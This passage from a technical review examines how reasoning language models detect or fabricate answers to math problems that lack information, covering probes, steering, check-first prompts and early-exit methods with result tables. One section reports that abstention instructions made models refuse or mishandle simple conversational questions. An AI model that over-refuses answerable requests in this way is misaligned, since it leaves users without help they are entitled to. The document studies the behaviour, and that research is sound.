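The researchers' explanation is that the model lacks the confidence to say "I don't know". They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. It was still fairly high in absolute terms when the probe crossed its threshold, averaging 79.7% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 90.9% for Qwen3-8B on SUM.

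The formula inflates these numbers. Suppose "I don't know" takes four tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 40% and the other three nearly 100%, because little else can follow. The geometric mean is 0.4^(1/4), or about 80%, even though the model had a 60% chance of starting a different answer. The probability of the first token would be a better measure of how close the model came to abstaining.

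### Separate directions for solvability and for saying so

In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) trained two probes on the same activations. The solvability probe, which they call the knowledge probe, predicts whether the problem can be solved. The verbalization probe predicts whether the model treats it as unsolvable. If the model invents the worker's weekend hours, the first probe should output "unsolvable" and the second should output "solved".

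The researchers used ReliableMath, a benchmark of 313 solvable problems from high-school to Olympiad level and 1,102 unsolvable variants. Each variant either lacks essential information or contains a contradiction. Seven models answered the problems, and the researchers took 20 evenly spaced tokens from each trace. Llama 3.3 70B labeled each trace by how the model that produced it had treated the problem. On 100 traces, its labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.94 with each).

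One example problem asks for the number of license plates with two different letters that must also be the same. Llama 3.1 8B ignored the contradiction and answered 1170. The solvability probe gave +0.72 and the verbalization probe gave −2.59. Read as log-odds, these scores mean a 67% probability that the problem is unsolvable and a 7% probability that the model will say so.

The researchers also varied the prompt. An "aware" prompt allowed the model to answer "unsolvable", a "biased" prompt added that the problem was very likely unsolvable, and a "conditioned" prompt also named the kind of flaw. For unsolvable problems, the last two columns of the table show how often replacing the standard prompt with the biased one changed only one probe's prediction.

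| Model | AUROC, solvability | AUROC, verbalization | Cosine between directions | Only solvability changes | Only verbalization changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.655 | 0.844 | 0.255 | 13.3% | 35.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.728 | 0.902 | 0.349 | 9.1% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.790 | 0.831 | 0.473 | 8.6% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.872 | 0.937 | 0.504 | 8.2% | 44.1% |
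| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.824 | 0.850 | 0.647 | 9.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.851 | 0.929 | 0.609 | 10.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.814 | 0.884 | 0.380 | 8.4% | 55.2% |

A cosine of 1 would mean that the two probes had found the same direction, and two random directions in a space this large would have a cosine near 0. The probes' directions therefore differ but overlap considerably, as expected if models abstain more often on unsolvable problems. Some of the difference may be noise from fitting. Comparing two solvability probes, each fitted on half of the problems, would show how much.

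Xiros and colleagues conclude that fabrication mainly reflects a change in verbalization, while the model's internal representation of solvability stays much the same. As evidence, they report that abstentions and fabrications differ more along the verbalization direction than along the solvability direction, and that hints in the prompt mostly change the verbalization probe's prediction.

The way the probes were trained made both results likely. The verbalization probe was trained to tell abstentions from fabrications, so it should separate them better. The solvability probe was trained on activations pooled from all the prompts, and a problem's solvability label is the same under every prompt. This training rewarded the probe for ignoring the prompt, so its stability is only weak evidence that the model's own assessment is stable.

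The conditioned prompt may also have inflated the solvability scores. The researchers used it only on unsolvable problems, so a probe could learn to associate its wording with unsolvability. Unsolvable problems made up 81% of the probe's training data, compared with 78% of ReliableMath, which suggests that the training data included the conditioned prompts. Even so, the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B was only 0.655, which is weak evidence that the model's internal state distinguishes solvable from unsolvable problems.

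Their comparison of early and late tokens is more informative. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the solvability probe performed above chance from the start of the trace and stayed roughly level. The verbalization probe began lower and rose until it overtook the solvability probe. The other two reasoning models showed the same pattern. This suggests that information about solvability is available early, while information about the verdict the model will express develops later. The pattern is compatible with the rising accuracy in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, where each estimate averaged over all the tokens so far.

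### What else a probe might pick up

Deleting a sentence from a problem can leave signs of the edit in the remaining text. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, use a problem that begins "After 16 minutes, that price drops to $0.2 per minute" and asks for the cost of a 36-minute call. The deletion removed the opening price, so "that price" refers to nothing. A probe could learn to detect such loose references, or the shorter text, without detecting whether the problem has enough values.

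Li and Gu split their problems more carefully than most. They kept all versions of a problem together in either the training set or the test set, and they checked the probe on 66 problems in matched solvable and unsolvable pairs. In Qwen3-4B, the mean AUROC across layers was 0.957, and the same probes scored 0.955 after the researchers trained the model to abstain. Matched pairs rule out differences of topic or source, but the damaged version is always the unanswerable one, so the probe could be detecting damage rather than unanswerability. A stronger control would delete irrelevant sentences from other problems, leaving some damaged problems answerable.

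These activations also came from the end of the reasoning, just before the model moved on to its answer. By then the model had often written down what was missing. On a separate test set, a judge found that 316 of 404 traces for unanswerable problems explicitly identified what was missing. The 0.957 score is therefore weak evidence that the model knows more than its trace contains.

A probe can reach perfect accuracy from the format of the problems alone. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, using a different dataset for each. The probe was 100% accurate, but its accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance for three classes, after they statistically removed the effects of each problem's source, the number of answer options and the response length.

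That collapse was inevitable because each type of reasoning came from exactly one dataset, so removing the source also removed the label. The experiment shows only that such a design can't separate the property of interest from the dataset. Answerability probes that compare original and edited versions of the same problems avoid this flaw, although the objection about damage still applies to them.

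A classifier that sees only the text can show how much the hidden activations add. Two studies of a related question, whether a trace's answer is correct, reached different results:

- Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared a probe on the first reasoning step with a classifier based on the words in that step. The AUROCs were 0.79 and 0.59.
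- Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, gave their text classifier eleven features of the whole trace, such as how often the model backtracked. It reached 0.78 and 0.77 on two models, against 0.81 for the probe on both.

A probe's advantage over a text classifier depends heavily on how good the classifier is and how much of the trace it is given. None of the three studies that probed for missing information in math problems reports a text-classifier baseline.

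Testing a probe on new datasets can also reveal whether it relies on accidents of its training data. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) studied questions about a passage that may not contain the answer. A trained classifier caught about 87% of unanswerable questions from the dataset it was trained on, but its recall fell by an average of 30.2% on other datasets. A simpler method used the difference between the average activations for unanswerable and answerable questions. Its recall was slightly lower on the original dataset but fell by only 7.4% on others. The best cutoff still varied between datasets.

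The direction transferred less well to questions with false assumptions, where its F1 was about 60% even with a new cutoff. Different kinds of unanswerable questions may therefore not share a single internal property. The good transfer from SUM to UMWP is encouraging for edited math problems, but it doesn't show that the same probe would work on a vague request from a user.

### What steering adds

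A probe can pick up information that plays no part in the model's decision. To test whether a direction found by a probe affects that decision, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations while it writes. If the model then abstains more often, the direction can influence abstention. Adding random directions of the same size is an important control, because any large disturbance may change what a model writes.

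Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, used this control on math and code problems that break a formal rule, such as computing the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. Across eleven models, a single direction separated these problems from matched answerable ones with a mean AUROC of 0.939 before the model had written anything, so the probe can't have picked up a written conclusion. In the model and task combinations with strong effects, steering changed responses 33 to 52 percentage points more often than random directions did. An effect counted as strong only if this difference was at least 30 points, so the range excludes weaker combinations.

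Impossible operations are also easier to spot than missing values, because a division by zero appears in the text of the problem and the worker's missing weekend hours don't. Du and Hu use "the model knows" only to mean that a simple linear method can find a signal before the answer begins. They don't assume that the model normally acts on that signal.

Xiros and colleagues steered models on 280 solvable and 280 unsolvable problems from ReliableMath, which includes problems with missing values. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, strong steering along the verbalization direction, alone or combined with the solvability direction, raised false abstention on solvable problems from about 1% to between 60% and 80%. Steering only at tokens where the solvability probe's output exceeded 0.5 kept false abstention low and still increased abstention on unsolvable problems. The combined direction worked best in the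 4B model, and the solvability direction alone worked best in Qwen3-30B-Instruct.

The improvement shows that the probe is useful for choosing when to steer. Because steering now depended on the probe's output, the improvement doesn't show that the model itself used the solvability direction to judge problems. Xiros and colleagues report no comparison with random directions. In Gemma 4 and Llama 3.1, steering moved the activations as intended but didn't produce a statistically significant change in the abstention rate at any strength. Those models also had a solvability direction, so a direction that a probe can read doesn't always affect the answer.

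Lavi and colleagues had more success with other versions of Llama and Gemma, perhaps because they chose their direction differently. They tried many candidates and kept the one that most increased the probability of the word "unanswerable". But such steering can make a model abstain without making it better at judging when it should. At the highest strength, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones.

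Steering can also fail when the probe is accurate. Yuan and colleagues' best probe predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.95, yet steering improved accuracy by at most four percentage points, and replacing activations with ones from correct traces often lowered it. This is a harder test than abstention, though, because recovering from an error requires a correct calculation, whereas a model that has detected a missing value only has to stop.

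Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They measured how strongly the model preferred words that begin an answer over words that begin an abstention, just before it wrote its first word. In ten instruction-tuned models, this preference distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, but it still favored answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones. A small set of components, typically about 5% of the total, causally affected the preference. Those that favored answering acted in earlier layers, and those that favored abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the earlier components' effect.

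Nguyen and colleagues amplified the later components by a factor of up to 1,000, but the rate of unsupported answers hardly changed. They tested the models on general knowledge and reading comprehension questions, where the models were choosing the first word of a short reply. A reasoning model working on the pay problem may make that choice hundreds or thousands of tokens later, after it has written down an invented number of hours.

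## Telling the model to check solvability before it solves

The easiest way to make a model decide earlier whether to answer is to add a sentence or two to the prompt telling it to check that the problem contains all the necessary information, then either solve it or report what is missing. Given the pay problem, a model that follows this instruction should say that the weekend hours are missing before it calculates anything. Such instructions increase abstention in nearly every test, usually with a small loss of accuracy. But models given them often still produce unsupported answers to between a fifth and a half of unanswerable problems.

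### From permission to abstain to a required check

Li and Gu use one of the plainest wordings. In two sentences, they tell the model to answer if the question is answerable from the given information and to abstain if it isn't, but they give it no procedure for deciding.

Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025) wrote a check-first prompt in *Revisiting Overthinking in Long Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Doubt*, and Gu and colleagues later reused it. The prompt tells the model to check, "Before reasoning deeply", whether all the necessary information is available and to state anything missing or ambiguous. If nothing is missing, the model should answer in as few tokens as possible. This brevity instruction is unrelated to missing values, so it is hard to tell which part of the prompt causes which effect.

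In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) tell the model to begin its response with the words "Clarification Question" if it needs information. In *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) add a line such as "Please solve these problems with criticism" to the prompt, without mentioning missing information or abstention.

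The prompt's wording also affects the response, since a model told only to abstain may not offer the formula 75 + 12h. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Ask, Condition or Abstain* that prompting alone didn't make models reliably ask, answer conditionally or abstain.

### How much the instructions helped

The table compares results with and without an instruction on problems that lack information.

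| Study | Model | What counts as success | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Final answer abstains | 18.6% | 52.7% |
| Gu and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Final answer abstains | 21.1% | 65.8% |
| Li and Gu | Qwen3-4B | Trace ends unaided and the answer abstains | 47.0% | 74.8% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Model identifies the problem as incomplete | 4.6% | 45.7% |
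| Huang and colleagues | Five reasoning models | Response asks for information | about 25% | about 50% |

These figures can't be used to rank the instructions. Given the same check-first prompt, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B abstained on 73.7% to 96.7% of the problems in Peng and colleagues' four missing-premise sets, depending on the set, but on 52.7% in Gu and colleagues' mixture, which adds medicine, history and graduate-level science. Even without an instruction, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B abstained on the missing-premise GSM8K problems 38.1% of the time in Peng and colleagues' baseline but 24.6% of the time in Fan and colleagues' test.

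The measures differ too. Qiu and colleagues let the model interact for several turns and give it negative feedback when it tries to solve an incomplete problem, so some detections may follow a rejected answer. Huang and colleagues changed their scoring along with the prompt. DeepSeek-R1 judged whether the response asked a question when the prompt contained only the problem, but a program searched for the word "clarification" when the prompt included the instruction. Some of the rise from 25% to 50% may come from the change in scoring.

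Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons across studies. In Peng and colleagues' tests of four reasoning models, the check-first prompt raised abstention by 39 to 49 percentage points on the GSM8K problems and by 7 to 31 points on the harder MATH problems. Qiu and colleagues' instruction raised detection of incomplete problems in seven of eight comparisons across four small models and two test sets. In the eighth, Qwen3-1.7B's detection rate fell from 90.5% to 86.1% on problems adapted from MetaMATH, another math collection. The 90.5% baseline is oddly high, since the same model detected only 52.6% of the incomplete GSM8K problems without the instruction.

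### Finding the gap and acting on it

Gu and colleagues' results suggest that a check-first prompt helps a model detect more missing values, but has a much larger effect on whether it abstains after detecting one. With the prompt, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's detection rate rose from 45.3% to 56.5%, while the rate at which it abstained after detecting a missing value rose from 41.1% to 93.3%. If this second rate had stayed at 41.1%, the extra detections would have raised overall abstention to about 23%, not 52.7%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the same calculation gives 29% instead of 65.8%.

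The detection-to-abstention gap therefore shrank from 26.7 to 3.8 percentage points in the first model and from 31.8 to 7.0 in the second. About 92% of the remaining failures in the DeepSeek model and 80% in the Qwen model occurred without any explicit detection.

Huang and colleagues found something similar in traces where DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Plus failed to ask about a missing premise despite the instruction. Only about one in five of these traces acknowledged a need to ask, but about three-quarters dealt with the gap, for example by assuming a value. A model can thus assume 4 weekend hours without judging the problem incomplete.

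Peng and colleagues instead think that a prompt to question the problem works because it breaks reasoning models' habit of deferring too much to the user's question and repeatedly doubting their own work. Their measurements on complete problems only partly support this. With the prompt, the share of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces that rechecked correct work fell from 62% to 38.2% on MATH-500 but rose from 5.9% to 17.2% on GSM8K.

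### Reasoning backward from the goal

A more elaborate instruction makes the model list what it needs before it looks for an answer. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Thinking Enhances Missing Information Detection in Large Language Models*, have the model start from the quantity the question asks for, work backward to everything that quantity depends on, and label each requirement as available, derivable or missing. For the pay problem, this would go as follows:

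1. The goal is the worker's weekly pay, which is her weekday pay plus her weekend pay.
2. Weekday pay requires an hourly rate, the hours per weekday and the number of weekdays. The problem gives $3 and 5 hours, and a week has five weekdays.
3. Weekend pay requires a weekend rate and the weekend hours. The rate is derivable, because double $3 is $6.
4. The weekend hours are neither stated nor derivable, so the model labels them missing.
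5. Because one requirement is missing, the model reports that the problem is incomplete and names the weekend hours.

In Liu and colleagues' notation, the model looks for the smallest set of extra facts M that, together with the available facts A, is enough to derive the goal G (A ∪ M ⊢ G). If M is empty, the problem is complete. Here M contains only the weekend hours.

The researchers tested the method on 105 GSM8K problems, 52 of them incomplete, and 101 MATH problems, 39 of them incomplete. The models had to decide whether each problem was missing information. Each cell gives accuracy without reverse thinking, then with it.

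| Model | Incomplete GSM8K | Complete GSM8K | Incomplete MATH | Complete MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.4% → 94.2% | 96.2% → 98.1% | 61.5% → 76.9% | 93.6% → 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.6% → 92.3% | 77.4% → 96.2% | 60.5% → 79.4% | 82.3% → 98.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.8% → 82.7% | 58.5% → 62.3% | 20.5% → 59.0% | 80.7% → 75.8% |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest and weakest of the three models, improved most on incomplete problems, but it also became more likely to call complete MATH problems incomplete. GPT-5 improved by three problems out of 105 on GSM8K and made a larger gain on incomplete MATH problems, from 24 to 30 out of 39. The figure of 79.4% for DeepSeek-V3 on incomplete MATH problems with reverse thinking is probably wrong, because the model's overall MATH score with that method implies that it recognized 27 of the 39, or 69.2%.

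Reasoning backward may not be what helps. The method used about 2.3 times as many tokens as ordinary step-by-step prompting, and Liu and colleagues didn't compare it with a simple check-first instruction. When they removed its components one at a time for GPT-3.5-turbo on the MATH set, overall accuracy fell from 69.3% to between 61.4% and 67.3%, still above the 57.4% for ordinary prompting. Listing the requirements explicitly might account for much of the gain, whichever direction the model works in.

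The method also introduces errors. Models sometimes flagged a value as missing when they could have derived it. An example would be flagging the $6 weekend rate because the problem never states it. Sometimes they output only that "additional parameters are required", without specifying what the user should supply. On problems with long chains of requirements, the analysis could be incomplete or contradictory.

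### When instructions don't work

Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) tested in *DNR Bench* whether instructions stop models from reasoning unnecessarily. "DNR" stands for "Don't Reason", and the benchmark has 150 prompts that are easy for people but tend to trigger long reasoning in models. Fifty are unanswerable. One of these gives arithmetic for the location of a child's lakeside concert stall and the tempo of its music, then asks for the color of the stage curtains.

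Telling models to abstain where appropriate helped some far more than others. With a 1,000-token limit, GPT-4o's score on the unanswerable prompts rose from 42% to 98%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score in thinking mode rose from 12% to 82%. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 0% to only 20%, and o3-mini's score at high effort rose from 0% to 2%.

The token limit explains part of this difference. With instructions and no limit, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did better than GPT-4o on average across all categories. In one problem, a recipe uses 60% of 200 mL of milk in the batter and splits the rest equally between frosting and glaze, yet the frosting uses 70 mL. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B identified the contradiction early but wrote more than 29,000 tokens in an attempt to resolve it. With instructions, it answered correctly in 2,760 tokens, which would still have failed under the 1,000-token limit. Instructions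 can therefore correct the answer even when the model still over-reasons. With instructions, the reasoning models wrote 2 to 20 times as many tokens as GPT-4o, compared with up to 70 times without them.

The instructions also caused new errors. Each prompt in one group of 25 mentions a hard problem in passing and then asks something simple. In one, the user says a friend is modeling how a black hole bends light, then asks how things are going. Without instructions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually replied appropriately, scoring 84% and 80%. With instructions for handling unanswerable questions, they scored 8% and 4%, and neither answered the user's question in the black hole example. The judge accepts no extra material in this category, so the scoring is strict, but each model still passed 19 fewer prompts with the instructions than without them.

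In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, models had high failure rates on SUM even though the prompt offered "I don't know" as a reply, which is further evidence that permission to abstain isn't enough.

*Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reports that slight changes to the conditions of familiar problems reduced models' performance by more than 50%, and that neither added instructions nor worked examples solved this. Its problems are in Chinese and have altered conditions, not necessarily missing ones. Still, a model may likewise reproduce the original solution when a number is deleted from a familiar exercise.

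### What the instructions cost on answerable problems

In Gu and colleagues' test, the check-first prompt lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 91.8% to 89.1% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and from 97.5% to 94.0% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. The models declined only 0.4% and 1.2% of these questions, so most of the lost accuracy came from wrong answers, not false abstention. The prompt's request to use as few tokens as possible may well be the cause, because responses to answerable questions became 38% and 46% shorter.

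Brevity can't be the whole explanation, though. Li and Gu's two sentences contain no request for short answers, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy on answerable problems still fell from 92.1% to 90.0% with no false abstentions. Qwen3-4B lost only 0.3 points. With Ma and colleagues' request for criticism, two 7-billion-parameter models lost 1.4 and 2.1 points, but their scores for recognizing flawed problems rose from 43.6% to 66.9% and from 63.1% to 69.5%. Only about 12% of the benchmark's flawed problems have undefined variables, so these gains are weak evidence about missing values in particular.

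Peng and colleagues report that their prompt raised average accuracy, but almost all of the gain came from GSM8K-Zero, a set of very easy questions meant to expose unnecessary reasoning. On GSM8K and MATH-500, accuracy rose or fell by at most 1.2 points.

Unnecessary clarification requests are more common on harder math problems. With Huang and colleagues' instruction, the five models produced them for at most 2.5% of the complete MATH 500 problems, but for 3.8% to 8.3% of the complete problems from Omni-MATH, a harder competition set. A model may misclassify a problem as incomplete when it can't find a way to solve it.

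Suppose again that 50 of every 1,000 requests lack a value. If Grok 3 mini performed as it did on Omni-MATH, the instruction would lead it to ask about 11 more useful questions and about 46 more needless ones. If Qwen3-4B performed as it did in Li and Gu's test, the two-sentence instruction would add about 14 correct abstentions and 6 false ones. Whether an instruction is worth including therefore depends on the model and on how hard the requests are.

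Someone who forgets to mention the weekend hours doesn't know that anything is missing, so they have no reason to ask the model to check. For such a user, the figure of about 25% that Huang and colleagues measured with prompts containing only the problem is more realistic than the 50% they measured with the instruction. A developer can add the instruction to every conversation, but then its drawbacks also affect complete requests. Li and Gu point out that the instruction also takes up space in every prompt and stops working once it is removed, so they train the model to behave as if the instruction were always there.

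## Stopping the reasoning once a gap is noticed

A check-first prompt is the same for every problem and takes effect before the reasoning begins. Another approach is to monitor the trace as the model writes it and intervene only when something suggests a value is missing. On the pay problem, the monitoring program would ideally interrupt after the model notes that the weekend hours are missing and before it assumes 4. In the main test of this approach, abstention more than tripled in two of five models, with a small loss of accuracy. But when the researchers cut the reasoning short without also telling the model not to make assumptions, it fabricated more answers than before.

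### Early exit on problems that have answers

Early exit means ending the reasoning trace before the model would end it. Researchers developed it to save computing time, because reasoning models often reach the right answer and then keep checking it. Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, cut traces short at various points on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. For about 75% of the problems, stopping at one or more of these points gave a correct answer, and for 36.7% at least one such point came in the first half of the trace.

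Their method, DEER, looks for such a point while the model is running:

1. The model reasons until it writes a word such as "Wait", which often marks a change of approach.
2. The program replaces that word with a request for the final answer, and the model writes a trial answer.
3. The program averages the probabilities of the trial answer's tokens to get a confidence score.
4. If the score exceeds a threshold, usually 0.95, the program ends the reasoning and the model writes its final response.
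5. Otherwise, the program discards the trial answer and the model continues reasoning.

Dynasor-CoT, from *Reasoning Without Self-Doubt* (Fu and colleagues, 2025), also prompts the model for trial answers as it reasons, but it stops the reasoning based on repetition instead of confidence, for example when the same answer comes up three times in a row. Fu and colleagues report that it uses up to 29% fewer tokens on three sets of math problems without losing accuracy.

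Both methods treat a stable answer as ready to report. If the model has already assumed 4 weekend hours, its trial answer of $123 may be confident and may recur at every interruption, so either method could stop there and report a fabricated answer. Either could also stop on a stable "I don't know", because both favor whichever response the model is currently inclined to give. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) points out that even on solvable problems, a model can repeat the same wrong trial answer for several steps while it is still exploring.

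Some methods let a model abstain partway through its reasoning for a reason other than a missing value. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), for example, covers well-posed questions that a particular model will probably get wrong.

### Inserting an instruction when a probe detects a gap

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* combines early exit with the answerability probe that its researchers trained on SUM. The method works as follows:

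1. The model starts reasoning under a prompt that forbids extra assumptions and offers "I don't know" as a reply.
2. The program splits the trace into segments at cues such as "wait".
3. At the end of each segment, the probe estimates the probability that the problem is unanswerable.
4. If the probability is below a threshold, the model continues to the next cue.
5. If the probability exceeds the threshold, the program inserts an instruction into the trace. It warns that the question may lack information, forbids assumptions, and tells the model to stop and reply "I don't know" if its reasoning depends on a missing value.
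6. The program also allows an early exit, so that the model can answer then instead of reasoning until it runs out of tokens.

The researchers tested the method on 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable problems from SUM. Each cell in the table gives the abstention rate on the unanswerable problems, then accuracy on the answerable ones.

| Model | Unmodified | DEER | Dynasor-CoT | Probe and instruction |
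|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% / 62.0% | 24.3% / 60.9% | 35.9% / 55.3% | 60.9% / 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% / 69.7% | 28.9% / 63.7% | 56.3% / 62.7% | 73.9% / 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% / 70.4% | 39.8% / 63.8% | 51.2% / 66.2% | 74.3% / 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% / 60.9% | 63.4% / 63.8% | 65.6% / 60.3% | 75.3% / 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% / 66.6% | 63.9% / 68.2% | 66.2% / 63.4% | 78.2% / 65.0% |

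The unmodified models had the same starting prompt, which allowed them to say "I don't know", so the improvement is in addition to any effect of that permission. The inserted instruction mostly repeats the prompt, but it comes later and also warns that this particular question may be flawed.

For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the method produced 150 more correct abstentions and seven fewer correct answers. The gain far outweighs the loss when half of the problems are unanswerable. If only 50 of every 1,000 requests lacked a value, the same rates would give about 26 more correct abstentions and 23 fewer correct answers. The estimate of 23 is uncertain because it is based on a difference of seven problems. Accuracy also misses some false abstentions, since it doesn't fall when the model declines an answerable problem that it would otherwise have got wrong.

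Much of the improvement on SUM came from models running out of tokens less often, rather than from less fabrication. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, cases of running out of tokens before answering, called cognitive fixation, fell from 53.9% to 11.3%, while hallucinated answers fell from 25.0% to 14.8%. The drop in cognitive fixation thus accounts for about four-fifths of the net gain in abstention.

The researchers also tested the method on 300 unanswerable and 300 answerable problems from UMWP, where fixation is much rarer. Abstention rose by 7 to 30 percentage points, hallucinated answers fell by 6 to 16 points, and accuracy fell by less than 2 points in every model. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B still fabricated answers to 39.7% of the unanswerable problems, down from 49.7%. Without the method, its responses to these problems averaged only 539 tokens, which probably left few cues at which to intervene.

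On SUM, 84% to 88% of the abstentions under the full method gave the correct reason, according to a judge model that compared each explanation with one written by GPT-4o. So the models did more than follow an instruction to say "I don't know", although the instruction's hint that something was missing may have helped them find the reason.

### Why stopping alone is not enough

The researchers removed the instruction and the early exit one at a time to separate their effects. The next table shows the results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on SUM.

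| Version | Correct abstention | Hallucinated answer | Cognitive fixation | Accuracy on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% | 69.7% |
| Early exit only | 43.5% | 35.2% | 21.3% | 70.0% |
| Instruction only | 49.7% | 16.2% | 34.2% | 69.0% |
| Both | 73.9% | 14.8% | 11.3% | 67.3% |

Early exit alone reduced fixation by 32.6 percentage points. Correct abstention rose by 22.4 points and hallucinated answers by the remaining 10.2. Stopping a trace makes the model reply, but it may reply with a number it made up. In the pay problem, a model that was still undecided about the weekend hours may settle on 4 when stopped.

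On SUM, early exit alone raised the rate of hallucinated answers by 6 to 14 points in all five models. The instruction alone lowered it by 3 to 10 points. On UMWP, early exit alone had little effect on hallucinated answers in most models, presumably because there were few endless reasoning traces to cut short.

The ablation also shows that the probe method abstains more often than Dynasor-CoT because of its instruction. With early exit but no instruction, the probe method abstained less often on SUM than Dynasor-CoT in every model (43.5% against 56.3% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B). The probe prevents the instruction from being applied to most answerable problems, and accuracy on these was higher than with Dynasor-CoT.

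When R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was interrupted as the probe crossed its threshold, it replied "I don't know" to 24.5% of SUM questions without an inserted instruction and to 80.6% with one. A useful further control would insert the same instruction at the first "wait" of every trace, regardless of the probe's output, to show how much accuracy the probe preserves.

### Choosing the trigger

A program can also use trial answers to decide when to insert the instruction. The researchers compared the probe with three such triggers: a single trial answer of "I don't know", three in a row, and one with a confidence above 0.95. The table gives abstention rates on SUM.

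| Model | Probe | One "I don't know" | Three in a row | Confident "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.9% | 53.1% | 47.9% | 37.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.9% | 41.6% | 35.7% | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 74.3% | 67.3% | 62.3% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.3% | 67.3% | 61.6% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.2% | 74.3% | 67.9% | 71.5% |

The probe did best in every model on SUM. It can respond before the model outputs "I don't know", whereas the other three triggers depend on that reply. Stopping at a single "I don't know" is the quickest of those three, but it is also more likely to interrupt answerable problems. In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, it lowered accuracy from 70.4% to 64.4%. Waiting for repetition or high confidence usually reduced this loss of accuracy, but the program then intervened on fewer unanswerable problems.

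For Qwen3 models, the probe has little advantage over trial answers in preventing fabrication. Qwen3-8B hallucinated answers to 12.4% of SUM's unanswerable problems with the probe, 10.9% with the single trial answer and 10.6% with the confident one. The probe's higher abstention rate came from fewer cases of fixation. On UMWP, Qwen3-8B abstained more often with a single "I don't know" than with the probe (91.3% against 87.3%), though accuracy fell to 90.0%, compared with 93.7% for the probe. A developer who can't train a probe could therefore get much of the benefit from trial answers, at least with these models.

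A program can also monitor the words of the trace. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, compiled 102 phrases, such as "cannot determine" and "missing information", that help distinguish traces for unanswerable problems from those for answerable ones. Every 250 tokens, their program calculates the number of these phrases per token so far and stops the reasoning if the rate is too high.

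To set the limit, the researchers run the model on ordinary solvable problems and record the highest density that each trace reaches. With 200 such traces and a target of at most 5% false stops, the limit is the 191st value in ascending order. If new solvable problems resemble the calibration problems, each has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the limit. This step needs no unanswerable problems, although the researchers used some to choose the phrases.

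Averaged over twelve models, the rule stopped the reasoning on 49% to 75% of unanswerable problems across four math test sets, and wrongly stopped it on 3% to 6% of answerable ones. The developer still has to decide what the program does after a stop, such as replying "I don't know" or asking for the missing value. The rule also can't catch a model that invents the weekend hours without expressing any doubt in its reasoning, and Gu and colleagues' results suggest that most failures are of this kind.

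### Thresholds that don't carry over

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* uses a probe threshold of 0.6 on SUM and 0.5 on UMWP. Users' questions don't come labeled with the dataset they resemble, so a deployed model needs one threshold that works across datasets.

Xie and colleagues tested how well a threshold transfers. They trained similar probes on GSM8K problems for four models, set each threshold using solvable GSM8K problems, and applied it to other sets. The table compares the probes with the phrase-counting rule. Each cell gives the lowest and highest rates among the four models.

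| Test set | Probe: false stops | Probe: stops on unanswerable problems | Phrases: false stops | Phrases: stops on unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K with a value removed | 3–7% | 33–88% | 4–9% | 50–88% |
| UMWP | 3–5% | 39–68% | 3–7% | 30–69% |
| MATH 500 with a premise removed | 31–40% | 87–96% | 4–6% | 73–83% |
| College and high-school math exams | 31–44% | 93–98% | 1–6% | 76–86% |

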